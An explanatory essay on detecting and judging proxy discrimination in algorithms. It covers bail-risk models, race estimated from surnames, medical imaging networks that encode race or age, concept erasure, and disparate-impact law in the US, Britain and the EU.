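One can test this on real decisions using New York City's pretrial records, which cover 264,379 cases from November 2008 to November 2013 in which a Black or white man was released before trial. The inputs resemble those of a widely used American bail tool: age, current charge, earlier convictions, earlier missed court dates and average income in the county of arrest. All of them are correlated with race, so a rule against correlated inputs would exclude every one. For example, 12% of the white men but only 4% of the Black men faced a drink-driving charge.

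The weights moved much less than this suggests. Black men were 3.5 points more likely to miss a court date than white men with the same values on the other inputs.

| Change in predicted risk of missing court | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Drink-driving charge | −7.2 points | −6.4 points |
| Ten more years of age | −2.8 points | −2.6 points |
| Violent charge | −5.6 points | −5.6 points |

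About a ninth of the weight on drink-driving came from race. With so many cases, even tiny changes are statistically significant, so the size of a change is a better guide than its significance.

One can remove this proxy effect by training the model with the race column and then entering the same average value of race for every defendant. In a simulation in which the court releases the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk, Black men would make up 63.6% of those released under a model that used race, 69.5% under one that left it out, and 70.4% under the corrected one. Compared with leaving race out, the correction would mean about 1,200 more Black men among the 132,000 people released, and the share who miss court would rise from 8.38% to 8.40%. Black men would still be underrepresented among those released, since they make up 76% of the sample.

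The test can give a false positive if race stands in for something the file omits, such as how hard it is to get a day off work for a hearing. It can also miss label bias that works entirely through an input. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, and a model predicts rearrest from neighbourhood, adding race may change nothing even though the neighbourhood's weight reflects policing. The records contain outcomes only for men whom judges released, so the selective labels problem applies to both versions of the model.

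### When nobody recorded the characteristic

All of these tests require data on each person's group, at least for a sample, and many organisations don't record it. American lenders usually estimate race from surname and address, as Coots and colleagues did for their study of online loans. The standard method combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname are Black, so the odds that the applicant is Black are 30 to 70. If the applicant's neighbourhood holds four times as large a share of the country's Black residents as of the country's other residents, the odds become 120 to 70, or a 63% chance.

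These estimates blur differences between groups. Suppose 20% of applicants belong to a group, and the method gives members an average probability of 0.6 and everyone else 0.1. A range of values in which 60% of people truly belong to the group will appear to have only 40% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1). A real proxy could therefore fall below the threshold, so *Now You See Me Now You Don't* recommends lowering the threshold to the level a true proxy would be expected to reach.

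Using estimated race can also exaggerate the disparity between groups. In the next example, an auditor knows only how many applicants in each district are likely to belong to group B.

| | District 1 | District 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Expected members of group B | 80 | 10 |
| Approved | 50 | 70 |

If the auditor labels everyone in District 1 as group B and everyone in District 2 as group A, district predicts the labels perfectly, with an AUC of 1. This test is circular because the auditor made the labels from district, the input under test. District's AUC for people's actual group is 0.85.

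The approval gap also depends on the method. With these labels, it is 20 points (70% against 50%). If the auditor instead counts each person in District 1 as 80% B and 20% A, and uses District 2's shares in the same way, the gap is 14 points. The second method assumes that the bank treats both groups alike within a district, which is part of what an audit should test.

*Bounds* avoid that assumption by giving every value the data allow. District 1 has only 20 applicants from group A, so between 30 and 50 of its 50 approvals went to group B. In District 2, between 0 and 10 approvals did. At one extreme, the bank approved 30 of the 90 applicants from group B and 90 of the 110 from group A. At the other, it approved 60 from each group. The gap in approval rates could therefore be anything from 48 percentage points in favour of group A to 12 in favour of group B.

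That range is too wide to show even which group is worse off, and this evidence gives little reason to trust either 14 or 20. Using surnames would narrow the range if they sorted people into cells made up almost entirely of one group. Even then, the bounds hold only if the census shares are accurate for applicants, who may differ from their neighbours. Asking a random sample of applicants to state their race would usually help more, if most of them answered.

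### Access, false alarms and misses

| Test | What the auditor needs | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy strength (AUC) | Inputs and group | The model ignores the revealing inputs | A small group of people whom one value gives away |
| Most revealing range of an input | Inputs and group | A cluster that arose by chance in a narrow range | Inputs that reveal the group only in combination |
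| Association and influence | The model's formula, inputs and group | Large terms that cancel out elsewhere in the formula | Many weak pieces in a complex model; curved relationships in the linear version |
| Changing the proxy in a causal graph | The model, and a graph with outside support | An arrow in the graph that doesn't exist | A missing arrow, or a proxy that nobody labelled |
| Training with and without race | Inputs, recorded outcomes and group | Race stands in for an unrecorded cause | Label bias that works entirely through an input |
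| Any of these tests with estimated race | Names, addresses and census figures | An address-based input that predicts address-based labels | A real proxy that blurred estimates pull below the threshold |

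## If a neural network encodes race or sex, does it use it?

A chest X-ray consists of pixels that mean nothing individually, so an auditor can't check or delete one as they could a postcode column. A neural network turns the pixels, layer by layer, into a list of numbers called *features* (1,024 of them in DenseNet-121, a common choice for X-rays). Its last layer calculates a score for each disease by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. As with the inputs, what the features reveal can differ from what the model uses. A network *encodes* race or sex if its features reveal a patient's group, and *uses* it if its disease scores depend on that information. Researchers have shown many times that medical imaging networks encode race or sex, but it is much harder to establish that they use it.

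### Reading race from X-rays

In *Reading Race* (2021), Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists can't do, or at least aren't trained to do. The X-rays came from three large collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and a third from Emory Hospital. With one standard type of network, the AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.97 to 0.99, and it was still 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from a hospital that wasn't in the network's training data.

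The obvious explanations did not account for the networks' ability to predict race from X-rays. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and recorded diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Dimming the brightest pixels, which show dense bone, left the networks' AUC for Black patients at 0.94 or above. The networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays. One ninth of an image was often nearly as informative as the whole. The AUC dropped substantially only when the images were severely degraded, as when blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72.

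Banerjee and colleagues then took a network trained only to detect disease and tried to predict race from its features. The AUC was 0.80 for Asian, 0.84 for white and 0.86 for Black patients. They concluded that such networks probably pick up cues about race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making". The result supports the first claim, but it gives no evidence about whether the network uses the cues in its decisions.

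### What a probe measures

That last experiment used a *probe*, which measures proxy strength with the network's features as the inputs. Researchers freeze the features and replace the last layer with a new one trained to predict race. The test does not use the original last layer, which makes the diagnosis. A hypothetical network with two features shows why this matters.

| Patient | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Probe for group (1 minus 2) | Disease score P (1 plus 2) | Disease score Q (feature 1 only) |
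|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, group A | 2 | 1 | +1 | 3 | 2 |
| Healthy, group B | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Sick, group A | 4 | 3 | +1 | 7 | 4 |
| Sick, group B | 3 | 4 | −1 | 7 | 3 |

The probe identifies everyone's group, with an AUC of 1. Score P still treats the groups identically, because adding the features cancels the difference between them. Score Q gives group A an extra point, so a cutoff of 3.5 catches the sick patient from group A and misses the one from group B. No probe can show which score the network uses, just as proxy strength couldn't show how each of the three banks used postcode.

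Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, made this argument and tested it on CheXpert. They probed four networks for race:

| What the network had learned from | AUC for white, Asian and Black patients |
|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients | 0.78, 0.80, 0.78 |
| X-rays of white patients only | 0.77, 0.79, 0.79 |
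| Everyday photographs, no X-rays | 0.77, 0.79, 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70, 0.75, 0.67 |

A network that had never seen an X-ray did as well on the probe as one trained on all the patients. A positive probe is therefore better evidence about what the images contain than about what a network trained to detect disease has learned. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test that catches every real case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

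### Comparing similar patients

They next examined the network's errors, using one threshold for all patients. For the label "no finding", a false positive means the network classifies a sick patient as healthy. The threshold gave a false positive rate of 20% overall, but the rate for Black patients in CheXpert was 3 percentage points higher. For pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, their false positive rate was 4 percentage points lower.

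Such gaps can come from differences between the patients. Black patients in CheXpert were 5 to 8 years younger on average than white and Asian patients, and fewer of them had an effusion. Glocker and colleagues therefore redrew the test set, sampling patients with replacement until the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same disease rates, and scored the same network again. The "no finding" gap disappeared, but the effusion gap remained, and the network was worse at detecting effusions in Black patients.

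Redrawing the test set helps explain a gap but doesn't reduce the harm to patients. If a network misses disease more often in young people, and a hospital's Black patients tend to be younger than its other patients, a larger share of Black patients will still go home undiagnosed. The method also relies on the recorded diagnoses, so it can't correct label bias.

To check more directly whether the disease network used race or sex, Glocker and colleagues plotted the directions along which its features varied most across patients. If racial groups differ along the direction that separates sick from healthy patients, the disease score will probably differ by race. They saw no such difference for race or sex. For comparison, they trained another network to predict race, sex and disease together. Its features separated patients by race and sex much more clearly, but mostly along directions other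 than the one for disease, and its diagnoses were about as accurate as the first network's.

The study found no strong evidence that the disease network used race. However, statistical tests did link being Black with a shift in the effusion score. Plots of a few directions can also miss weak effects spread over 1,024 features.

### Turning the encoding up and down

An experiment can provide better evidence than a plot. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022), researchers changed how strongly a network encodes age and watched whether the disparity changed too. Their method, *shortcut testing*, has five steps:

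1. Add a second last layer that predicts age from the same features as the disease layer.
2. During training, multiply the age layer's influence on the shared features by a chosen number. A positive number makes the features carry more information about age, and a negative number pushes that information out.
3. Repeat with 25 different numbers, five times each, to get 125 networks.
4. For each network, measure with a probe how well the features predict age, and measure how much its error rates change with patients' age.
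5. Calculate the rank correlation between the two measurements.

If the disparity rises as the network encodes age more strongly, the network has been using age as a shortcut. If the encoding is incidental, changing it should have no systematic effect on the disparity. The table gives the correlations, with signs set so that a positive number means stronger encoding goes with greater disparity.

| Prediction | Characteristic | Correlation | p-value |
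|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | Age | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, patients with it made 11 years older on average | Age | 0.67 | <0.001 |
| Effusion, ages balanced | Age | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 | <0.001 |
| Acne | Age | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The three effusion rows are a good check on the method, because Brown and colleagues created the bias by choosing which patients to leave out of training, and the correlation followed. These rows are also the clearest evidence that encoding an attribute is different from using it. Among networks that could predict age to within about nine years, error rates changed by 1.6% per decade of patients' age when the training data was balanced and by 47% when it was biased.

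The acne network encoded age strongly and missed far more acne in older patients, but Brown and colleagues found no clear sign of a shortcut. They suggest other causes for the gap, such as acne that looks different at different ages, or poorer labels. But the acne correlation is only slightly smaller than the one for effusion in the original data, and the two fall on either side of the usual cutoff for significance. I would read both as weak evidence of a small effect, rather than as evidence of a shortcut in one case and not the other.

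The test shows whether a shortcut is present, but not how much harm the shortcut does. It also requires retraining the network many times, so an outsider can't apply it to a finished commercial product.

### Fair in Boston, unfair elsewhere

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, varying the disease, the demographic characteristic, the training method and its settings. Networks that encoded a characteristic more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease, with correlations of 0.82 for age in "no finding" and 0.71 for race in effusion. This is compatible with the effusion experiments, because the strength of encoding can correlate with disparity among networks that learned one task from the same data and still predict it poorly when the data differ.

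Several training methods nearly closed the gaps in Boston without making the networks much worse at ranking patients. But for "no finding", networks with smaller gaps in how often they missed disease had larger gaps in calibration.

Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals. The networks with the best overall accuracy in Boston also tended to be the most accurate elsewhere, but fairness often didn't carry over. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and characteristic, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in 3 more the relationship was positive but weak.

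For example, one network trained on CheXpert wrongly classified sick men and sick women in that dataset as healthy at almost the same rate. When the same network was applied unchanged to the Boston images, the rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women, which opened a gap of about 3 points.

A hospital can't know in advance how a network will perform in places where it hasn't been tested. Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing a network using only the Boston results. On average, choosing the network whose features contained the least information about patients' groups led to smaller gaps between groups elsewhere than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. This would make sense if the link between a group and a disease varies from place to place, because a network that doesn't use the group is less affected when that link changes.

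The evidence is weaker than it looks. The comparison covers only 42 settings, too few to produce a p-value as small as the reported 10⁻⁹³, so the calculation probably counted repeated resamples of the same results as independent data. CheXpert is the only outside dataset that records race, so the findings about race come from a single test of transfer from Boston data to Stanford data.

### Foundation models

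Instead of training a network from scratch, many developers now take a *foundation model*, a large network already trained on huge numbers of images, and fit a small disease classifier to its features. These models also encode patients' characteristics. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports that probes of RAD-DINO, a model made for chest X-rays, reached AUCs on CheXpert of 0.90 for age, 0.78 for race and 1.00 for sex. Probes of DINOv2, which was trained on ordinary images, came close, with 0.85, 0.76 and 0.98.

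*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) fitted 117 disease classifiers to nine such models and tested them separately on the Boston and Stanford data. No classifier showed a significant racial difference in AUC. But at a shared threshold, false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 classifiers in Boston and 54 at Stanford. In the median Boston classifier, the racial group with the highest rate had 12 more false positives per 100 disease-free X-rays than the group with the lowest.

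Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern in models they trained on racially balanced data, and even in one with random weights, so changing the foundation model seems unlikely to remove the gap. They suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining.

Equal AUCs don't show that a classifier ignores race. If it added 10 points to every Asian patient's score, their ranking relative to each other and their AUC would stay the same, but more of the healthy ones would cross the threshold. Differences in how ill the patients are could have the same effect. The AUC comparison was also fairly insensitive. For a typical classifier, the racial gap in AUC had to be about 0.08 in Boston or 0.07 at Stanford to reach significance, even before correction for the number of tests.

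Pooling patients from different hospitals would have made the comparison between racial groups less reliable. Across all patients, the RAD-DINO classifier for a collapsed lung raised false alarms for 34% of Asian patients and 11% of Hispanic patients. But most of the Asian patients came from Stanford and all of the Hispanic patients came from Boston, so part of that gap may be a difference between hospitals.

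### Removing a characteristic from the features

If a network's features contain no information about race, its last layer can't use race. *Concept erasure* tries to remove this information by editing the features after training. Correcting hiring decisions through a language model's internal directions was a version of the same idea.

The standard method is LEACE, from *LEACE* (2023). It changes a patient's list of features x to

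new x = x − W⁺PW(x − average x)

W rescales the features so that they all vary equally and independently, P picks out the part that lies along the difference between the groups, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting that part gives the groups the same average on every feature. The paper includes a proof that no linear classifier, which only weights and adds features, can predict the group better than a constant guess if and only if these averages are equal. Of all edits of this kind that make the averages equal, LEACE changes the features least.

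The guarantee is precise, but it covers only linear probes, so the features can still contain information about race. Suppose a feature is always 0 in group B, and either −2 or +2, equally often, in group A. Its average is 0 in both groups, so a linear probe fails, but squaring the feature reveals everyone's group.

In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) erased age and sex from the features of RETFound, a foundation model for photographs of the retina. Linear probes then predicted either one no better than chance. A small neural network could still tell whether patients were 60 or older almost as well as before the erasure (AUC 0.721, down from 0.722). On a smaller dataset, the AUC fell further, from 0.896 to 0.774. A nonlinear classifier trained on erased features could therefore still use age.

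Some methods also block nonlinear readers. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents one that removes information gradually, so users can see how much usefulness they lose along the way. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that earlier nonlinear methods offered only limited guarantees. The LEACE paper conjectures that no practical method can block every possible reader without damaging the features, unless the user knows in detail how the data was generated.

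A linear trace can also survive if the characteristic is associated with the disease. Suppose 60% of group A and 20% of group B are sick, and sick patients score 10 points higher than healthy ones in both groups. Erasure must give both groups the same average score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are sick | 60% | 20% |
| Score if healthy | 0 | 4 |
| Score if sick | 10 | 14 |
| **Average score** | **6** | **6** |

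The averages match only because healthy members of group B score 4 points higher than healthy members of group A. A probe applied to everyone can barely detect the group (AUC 0.52), but among healthy people the score identifies it perfectly. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in general that when the characteristic and the diagnosis are associated, linear erasure must either destroy the linear signal for the disease or leave the characteristic readable among patients with the same diagnosis. They propose a variant of LEACE that equalises the averages separately for sick and healthy patients.

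This may explain a result in the LEACE paper. A classifier predicted people's professions from short biographies, and the typical gap between men and women in how often it identified their professions correctly was 0.198. Erasing gender from the classifier's features lowered the gap to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the altered features raised it to 0.158.

The table also shows how removing group information can harm patients. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, point out that if a model's features contain no trace of the group, it must predict disease at the same rate in every group, which is called demographic parity. With true disease rates of 60% and 20%, the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least 40 percentage points. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking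 Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, proved that removing group information has fundamental limits when the test patients resemble the training patients. Any benefit is therefore more likely to appear at a new hospital, where Yang and colleagues found one.

### When age or sex is medically relevant

Breast cancer is far more common in women, so a network that gave men and women the same scores would predict it poorly. Glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, is more complicated because it becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. If erasing age makes a network worse at finding glaucoma, the network may have treated old-looking eyes as diseased, which Sharma calls a shortcut, or the erasure may have removed real signs of glaucoma that resemble signs of age, which he calls an overlap.

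His test compares patients for whom age no longer predicts the diagnosis:

1. Erase age and sex from the features, retrain a simple disease classifier and record the loss in AUC.
2. Pair each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex and within two years of the same age, then repeat the training and erasure on these pairs alone.
3. Do the same after shuffling the ages and sexes among patients, to see how much accuracy any erasure of this size costs.
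4. Subtract that cost, and average over 20 different pairings.

In the matched pairs, erasure should still cause a loss if there is an overlap, but not if the model is using a shortcut. Sharma tested 12 combinations of model and disease, using six foundation models. Erasure lowered the AUC in all 12, by as much as 0.09 for glaucoma in PAPILA, a dataset of 420 eyes. Matching on age removed the loss there. In four of the other combinations, a small loss remained, which looked like an overlap until he also matched on sex. He concludes that shortcuts best explain all 12 losses.

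I am less sure that there was no overlap. When he planted a large artificial overlap in a set of retinal features, erasure lowered the AUC by 0.125, but the matched test detected a drop of only 0.007, barely above his detection threshold of 0.005. The classifier had recovered most of the lost signal from other features. The test was more sensitive on chest X-rays, where it detected 0.024 of a 0.075 loss.

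A shortcut in this sense isn't always a mistake either. Suppose the features in a retinal image are four times as common in people with glaucoma as in people without it. If 2% of 50-year-olds and 8% of 80-year-olds have the disease, the correct probabilities for patients with this image are about 8% and 26%, and a good doctor would worry more about the older patient. But if half of the 80-year-olds in the training data have glaucoma, a network that learns this rate will give the older patient a probability of 80%. It uses age in the same way in both cases, but the 80% is wrong because glaucoma is less common among 80-year-olds than the training data suggests. PAPILA's healthy volunteers were younger than its patients, so a network trained on it would probably exaggerate the effect of age in an ordinary clinic.

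The matched test therefore also requires a check of the disease rates at each age among the people the network will serve. In shortcut testing, by contrast, Brown and colleagues call the use of a characteristic a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. Among networks detecting enlarged hearts, some that encoded race more weakly were fairer and just as accurate. For effusion, networks that encoded age more weakly had slightly smaller disparities but were also less accurate, so somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

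A paired test of CVs changes the name and leaves the rest alone. The equivalent for an X-ray would compare the network's output for a patient with its output if that patient had been of the other sex. Petersen and colleagues argue that this comparison is hard to define, because sex affects the image in many ways and it is unclear which of these effects should change and which should stay fixed.

An auditor who has only a network's scores can check whether they rise with age among healthy patients. Such a rise may come from a real link between age and disease. Sharma argues that it can't, but in the glaucoma example a healthy 80-year-old would correctly get a higher score than a healthy 50-year-old with a similar image. A change in the correlation between age and score is more informative than its level. When Sharma trained RETFound further on PAPILA, its AUC for glaucoma stayed at about 0.83,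 while the correlation in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. On a larger dataset in which age and glaucoma were only weakly linked, further training raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.91 and the correlation only from 0.11 to about 0.15.

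## When is relying on a correlated feature discrimination, and when is it fair prediction?

Auditors can show that an input reveals race and that a model relies on it, but they can't test whether relying on it is wrong. Almost every useful input correlates with some protected characteristic, and groups sometimes differ in the true outcome as well as in the recorded one. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, reports that neither American courts nor programmers have an agreed definition of a racial proxy. Courts have accepted location and ancestry as proxies for race, but not pending criminal charges or certain hairstyles closely associated with race. The article argues that deciding what counts as a proxy is a moral and political choice, which purely technical methods cannot settle. That seems right, but people who disagree about the principle may still agree on which facts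 matter, and an insurer or a court can establish some of them.

### One postcode, three standards

Suppose a car insurer covers 2,000 drivers in a city with two districts.

| | Riverside | Hillside |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers from group A | 250 | 750 |
| Drivers from group B | 750 | 250 |
| Average yearly claims per driver | £600 | £400 |

If the insurer charges each district its average cost, drivers from group B pay £550 on average and drivers from group A pay £450. The insurer has no data on ethnicity, and nobody intended the gap. At least two explanations fit these figures:

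- **Streets.** Riverside has more car thefts and more dangerous junctions, so anyone who lives there costs £600 on average.
- **Mileage.** Drivers from group B average £700 and drivers from group A £300 in both districts, because more of group B have jobs that involve long drives at night.

Postcode has the same proxy strength, 0.75, under both explanations.

One standard is accuracy, which counts a model as fair if it predicts a legitimate outcome as well as possible and treats people with the same risk alike. The main argument for it is that someone loses money whenever a price is inaccurate. If the insurer charged everyone £500, Hillside drivers, including 250 from group B, would pay £100 more than they cost. A competitor that used postcode could attract them. If half of them left, the average cost of the remaining drivers would rise to £533, and the insurer would have to raise its price.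 Leaving sex out of an American lender's data similarly made women pay more than their repayment justified.

By this standard, postcode pricing is fair if the streets themselves cause the difference in costs. It is unfair if mileage causes it, because a driver from group A in Riverside would pay £600 and cost the insurer £300, while a driver from group B in Hillside would pay £400 and cost £700. In that case, the insurer should ask about mileage. Replacing postcode, the proxy, with mileage, the real cause, would make prices more accurate, but it would also widen the gap between the groups' average premiums from £100 to £400.

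Another standard is the model's effect on each group, and whether the insurer has a good enough reason for it. A driver loses the same £100 whether or not anyone intended it, and outsiders can usually observe prices more easily than motives or formulas. The attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states also say in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026) that looking at effects can expose disguised intentional discrimination and unconscious prejudice. They object only to unjustified effects, for instance when a less harmful option was available.

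Whether using postcode is fair therefore depends on the alternatives. Suppose thefts cause most of Riverside's extra costs, and most of the stolen cars had no alarm. If using alarms instead of postcode predicted claims equally well and cut the price gap to £40, the insurer would have little excuse for using postcode. If every alternative predicted claims much worse or widened the gap, postcode would be easier to defend.

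The main objection to judging by effects is that it pushes organisations to make decisions based on race. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, makes this argument and points out that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another. Its example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which white firefighters in New Haven did better than others on a promotion exam. The fire department could keep the results and risk a lawsuit over the disparity, or discard them and deny people promotions because of race. It discarded them and lost in the Supreme Court because it couldn't show strong evidence that keeping them would have been unlawful. The objection is powerful against a law that punishes gaps alone, but it has less force if employers have a workable way to justify a practice, because they can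 then keep a good exam.

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell defend a more demanding standard, under which a model is judged by whether it preserves inequality that the law aims to reduce. They divide fairness measures into *bias preserving* and *bias transforming*. A model that reproduced every recorded outcome would always satisfy a bias-preserving measure, such as the equal opportunity gap, but it could fail a bias-transforming one, such as the demographic parity difference. They argue that EU law aims both to stop new discrimination and to "level the playing field". An organisation that relies on bias-preserving measures may therefore have to justify the disparities that remain.

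Wachter and colleagues open with the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used in 2020 when the pandemic prevented A-level exams. It adjusted pupils' grades to match their schools' past results. This raised grades at small private schools and lowered them at large state schools, which had more pupils from ethnic minorities. After a public outcry, the authorities raised grades to what teachers had predicted. Wachter and colleagues point out that this fixed the technical fault but not the unequal access to good schools and tutoring behind the past results. But the example doesn't isolate their standard, because someone who cared only about accuracy could also object that the algorithm was inaccurate for strong pupils at weak schools. It is harder to judge a model that accurately predicts an unjust difference.

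The insurer could be in that position. If landlords and banks once kept group B out of Hillside, accurate premiums make its members pay more on average because of that exclusion. The same gap is much less troubling if well-off members of group B moved to Riverside because they liked it. The insurer can't tell from the claims file which happened. Charging everyone £500 would be an imprecise remedy. It would save group B £50 per driver on average, but its 250 members in Hillside would pay £100 more, and 250 members of group A in Riverside would pay £100 less.

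### Business necessity in American law

American law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from *disparate impact*, which means using a neutral practice that harms one group more without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company.

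Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, now sets out three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an effective alternative with less impact.

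Congress didn't define *business necessity*, and the outcome of a case about a hiring model can depend on the definition. A vendor might show that applicants with high scores resemble an employer's current staff, which gives the score a plausible link to the job. A stricter standard would require evidence that people with high scores later do the job better. The study of the hiring vendor pymetrics had no evidence either way on whether this was true of the company's models.

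The Office of Legal Counsel favours the looser standard. Its opinion of 9 June 2026 concludes that an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. It treats aptitude tests and background checks as job-related unless someone shows otherwise, and limits liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It also describes neutral steps taken to change the racial balance as intentional discrimination. On a strict reading, a vendor that adjusts its models until groups pass at similar rates, as pymetrics tried to do, could face a claim from applicants who lose out.

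According to an article in the National Law Review, the opinion is the executive branch's legal position and does not change Title VII. No court had yet considered the opinion's interpretation when Epstein Becker Green reviewed it in *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

### The federal retreat and the states' response

The opinion is part of a wider change. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by NCLC, a consumer law organisation that opposes the change. The effects differ by area of law.

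**Hiring.** In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) told its offices to close all investigations of disparate-impact charges by the end of the month. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that a former Amazon delivery driver then sued the agency for dropping her case, which alleged that delivery quotas effectively denied drivers bathroom breaks. In October 2026, the EEOC withdrew its 2012 guidance on using arrest and conviction records, which reflect policing as well as conduct. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule.

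**Lending.** In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its rules and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The change took effect on 21 July, but *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (Greenberg Traurig) notes that courts may not agree with it. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn it on 29 October (Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, gives the plaintiffs' case). Theirs was the second such lawsuit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). In May, the CFPB also dropped loan prices, reasons for denial and detailed racial categories from the data it requires on small-business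 lending, which will make disparities harder for outsiders to measure.

**Housing and other areas.** The housing department proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its disparate-impact regulations. Kelly (2026) explains in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* that court rulings still recognise disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money in December 2025, and other agencies followed. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing such claims in August 2026.

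Lenders still face state law and private lawsuits. In their September 2026 guidance, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states say that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress. The guidance creates no new obligations, but it signals that they intend to keep enforcing existing ones. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules for lenders. A bank that uses postcode without discriminatory intent could therefore satisfy the federal regulator and still have to justify doing so under state law.

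Former federal officials quoted in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" on automated hiring. They have a point. Developers rarely choose an input to harm a group, so a law that covered only intentional discrimination would miss most of the ways models learn bias from records.

### When a proxy makes discrimination direct

In Britain and the EU, *direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, even without intent to discriminate. *Indirect discrimination* means applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can defend indirect discrimination, but generally not direct discrimination, by showing that its rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

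Predictive accuracy therefore does not always justify using a feature. In *Test-Achats*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the use of sex to set insurance premiums, although sex helps to predict claims. An insurer's model may still use features that correlate with sex. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* gives the example of part-time work, which could let a car insurer's model reflect women's safer driving. Because men also work part-time, using this feature would normally count as indirect discrimination, which the insurer could try to justify.

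The paper argues that discrimination is direct if a proxy is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic and significantly influences the decision. Pregnancy, as a proxy for sex, is the standard example. In the British case *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people above the state retirement age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 had to pay, so the rule discriminated directly by sex even though it didn't mention sex. British courts require an exact correspondence, which means that everyone the rule disadvantages must belong to the protected group, though the rule need not disadvantage the whole group.

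The EU court is less strict. In *WABE*, it ruled that an employer's ban on all visible signs of belief was not direct discrimination, but that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be, because some religions require a head covering. But in *Jyske Finans*, it refused to treat country of birth as inextricably linked to ethnic origin.

Riverside's postcode would fail the British test, since 250 of the 1,000 drivers who pay more belong to group A. The reason for using it could still matter. In the 2015 *CHEZ* case, a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters about six metres up, out of reach, in a mainly Roma district. The EU court held that this was direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin, and that a shopkeeper there who wasn't Roma could also complain. An insurer that chose postcode because of who lives in Riverside would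 be in a similar position.

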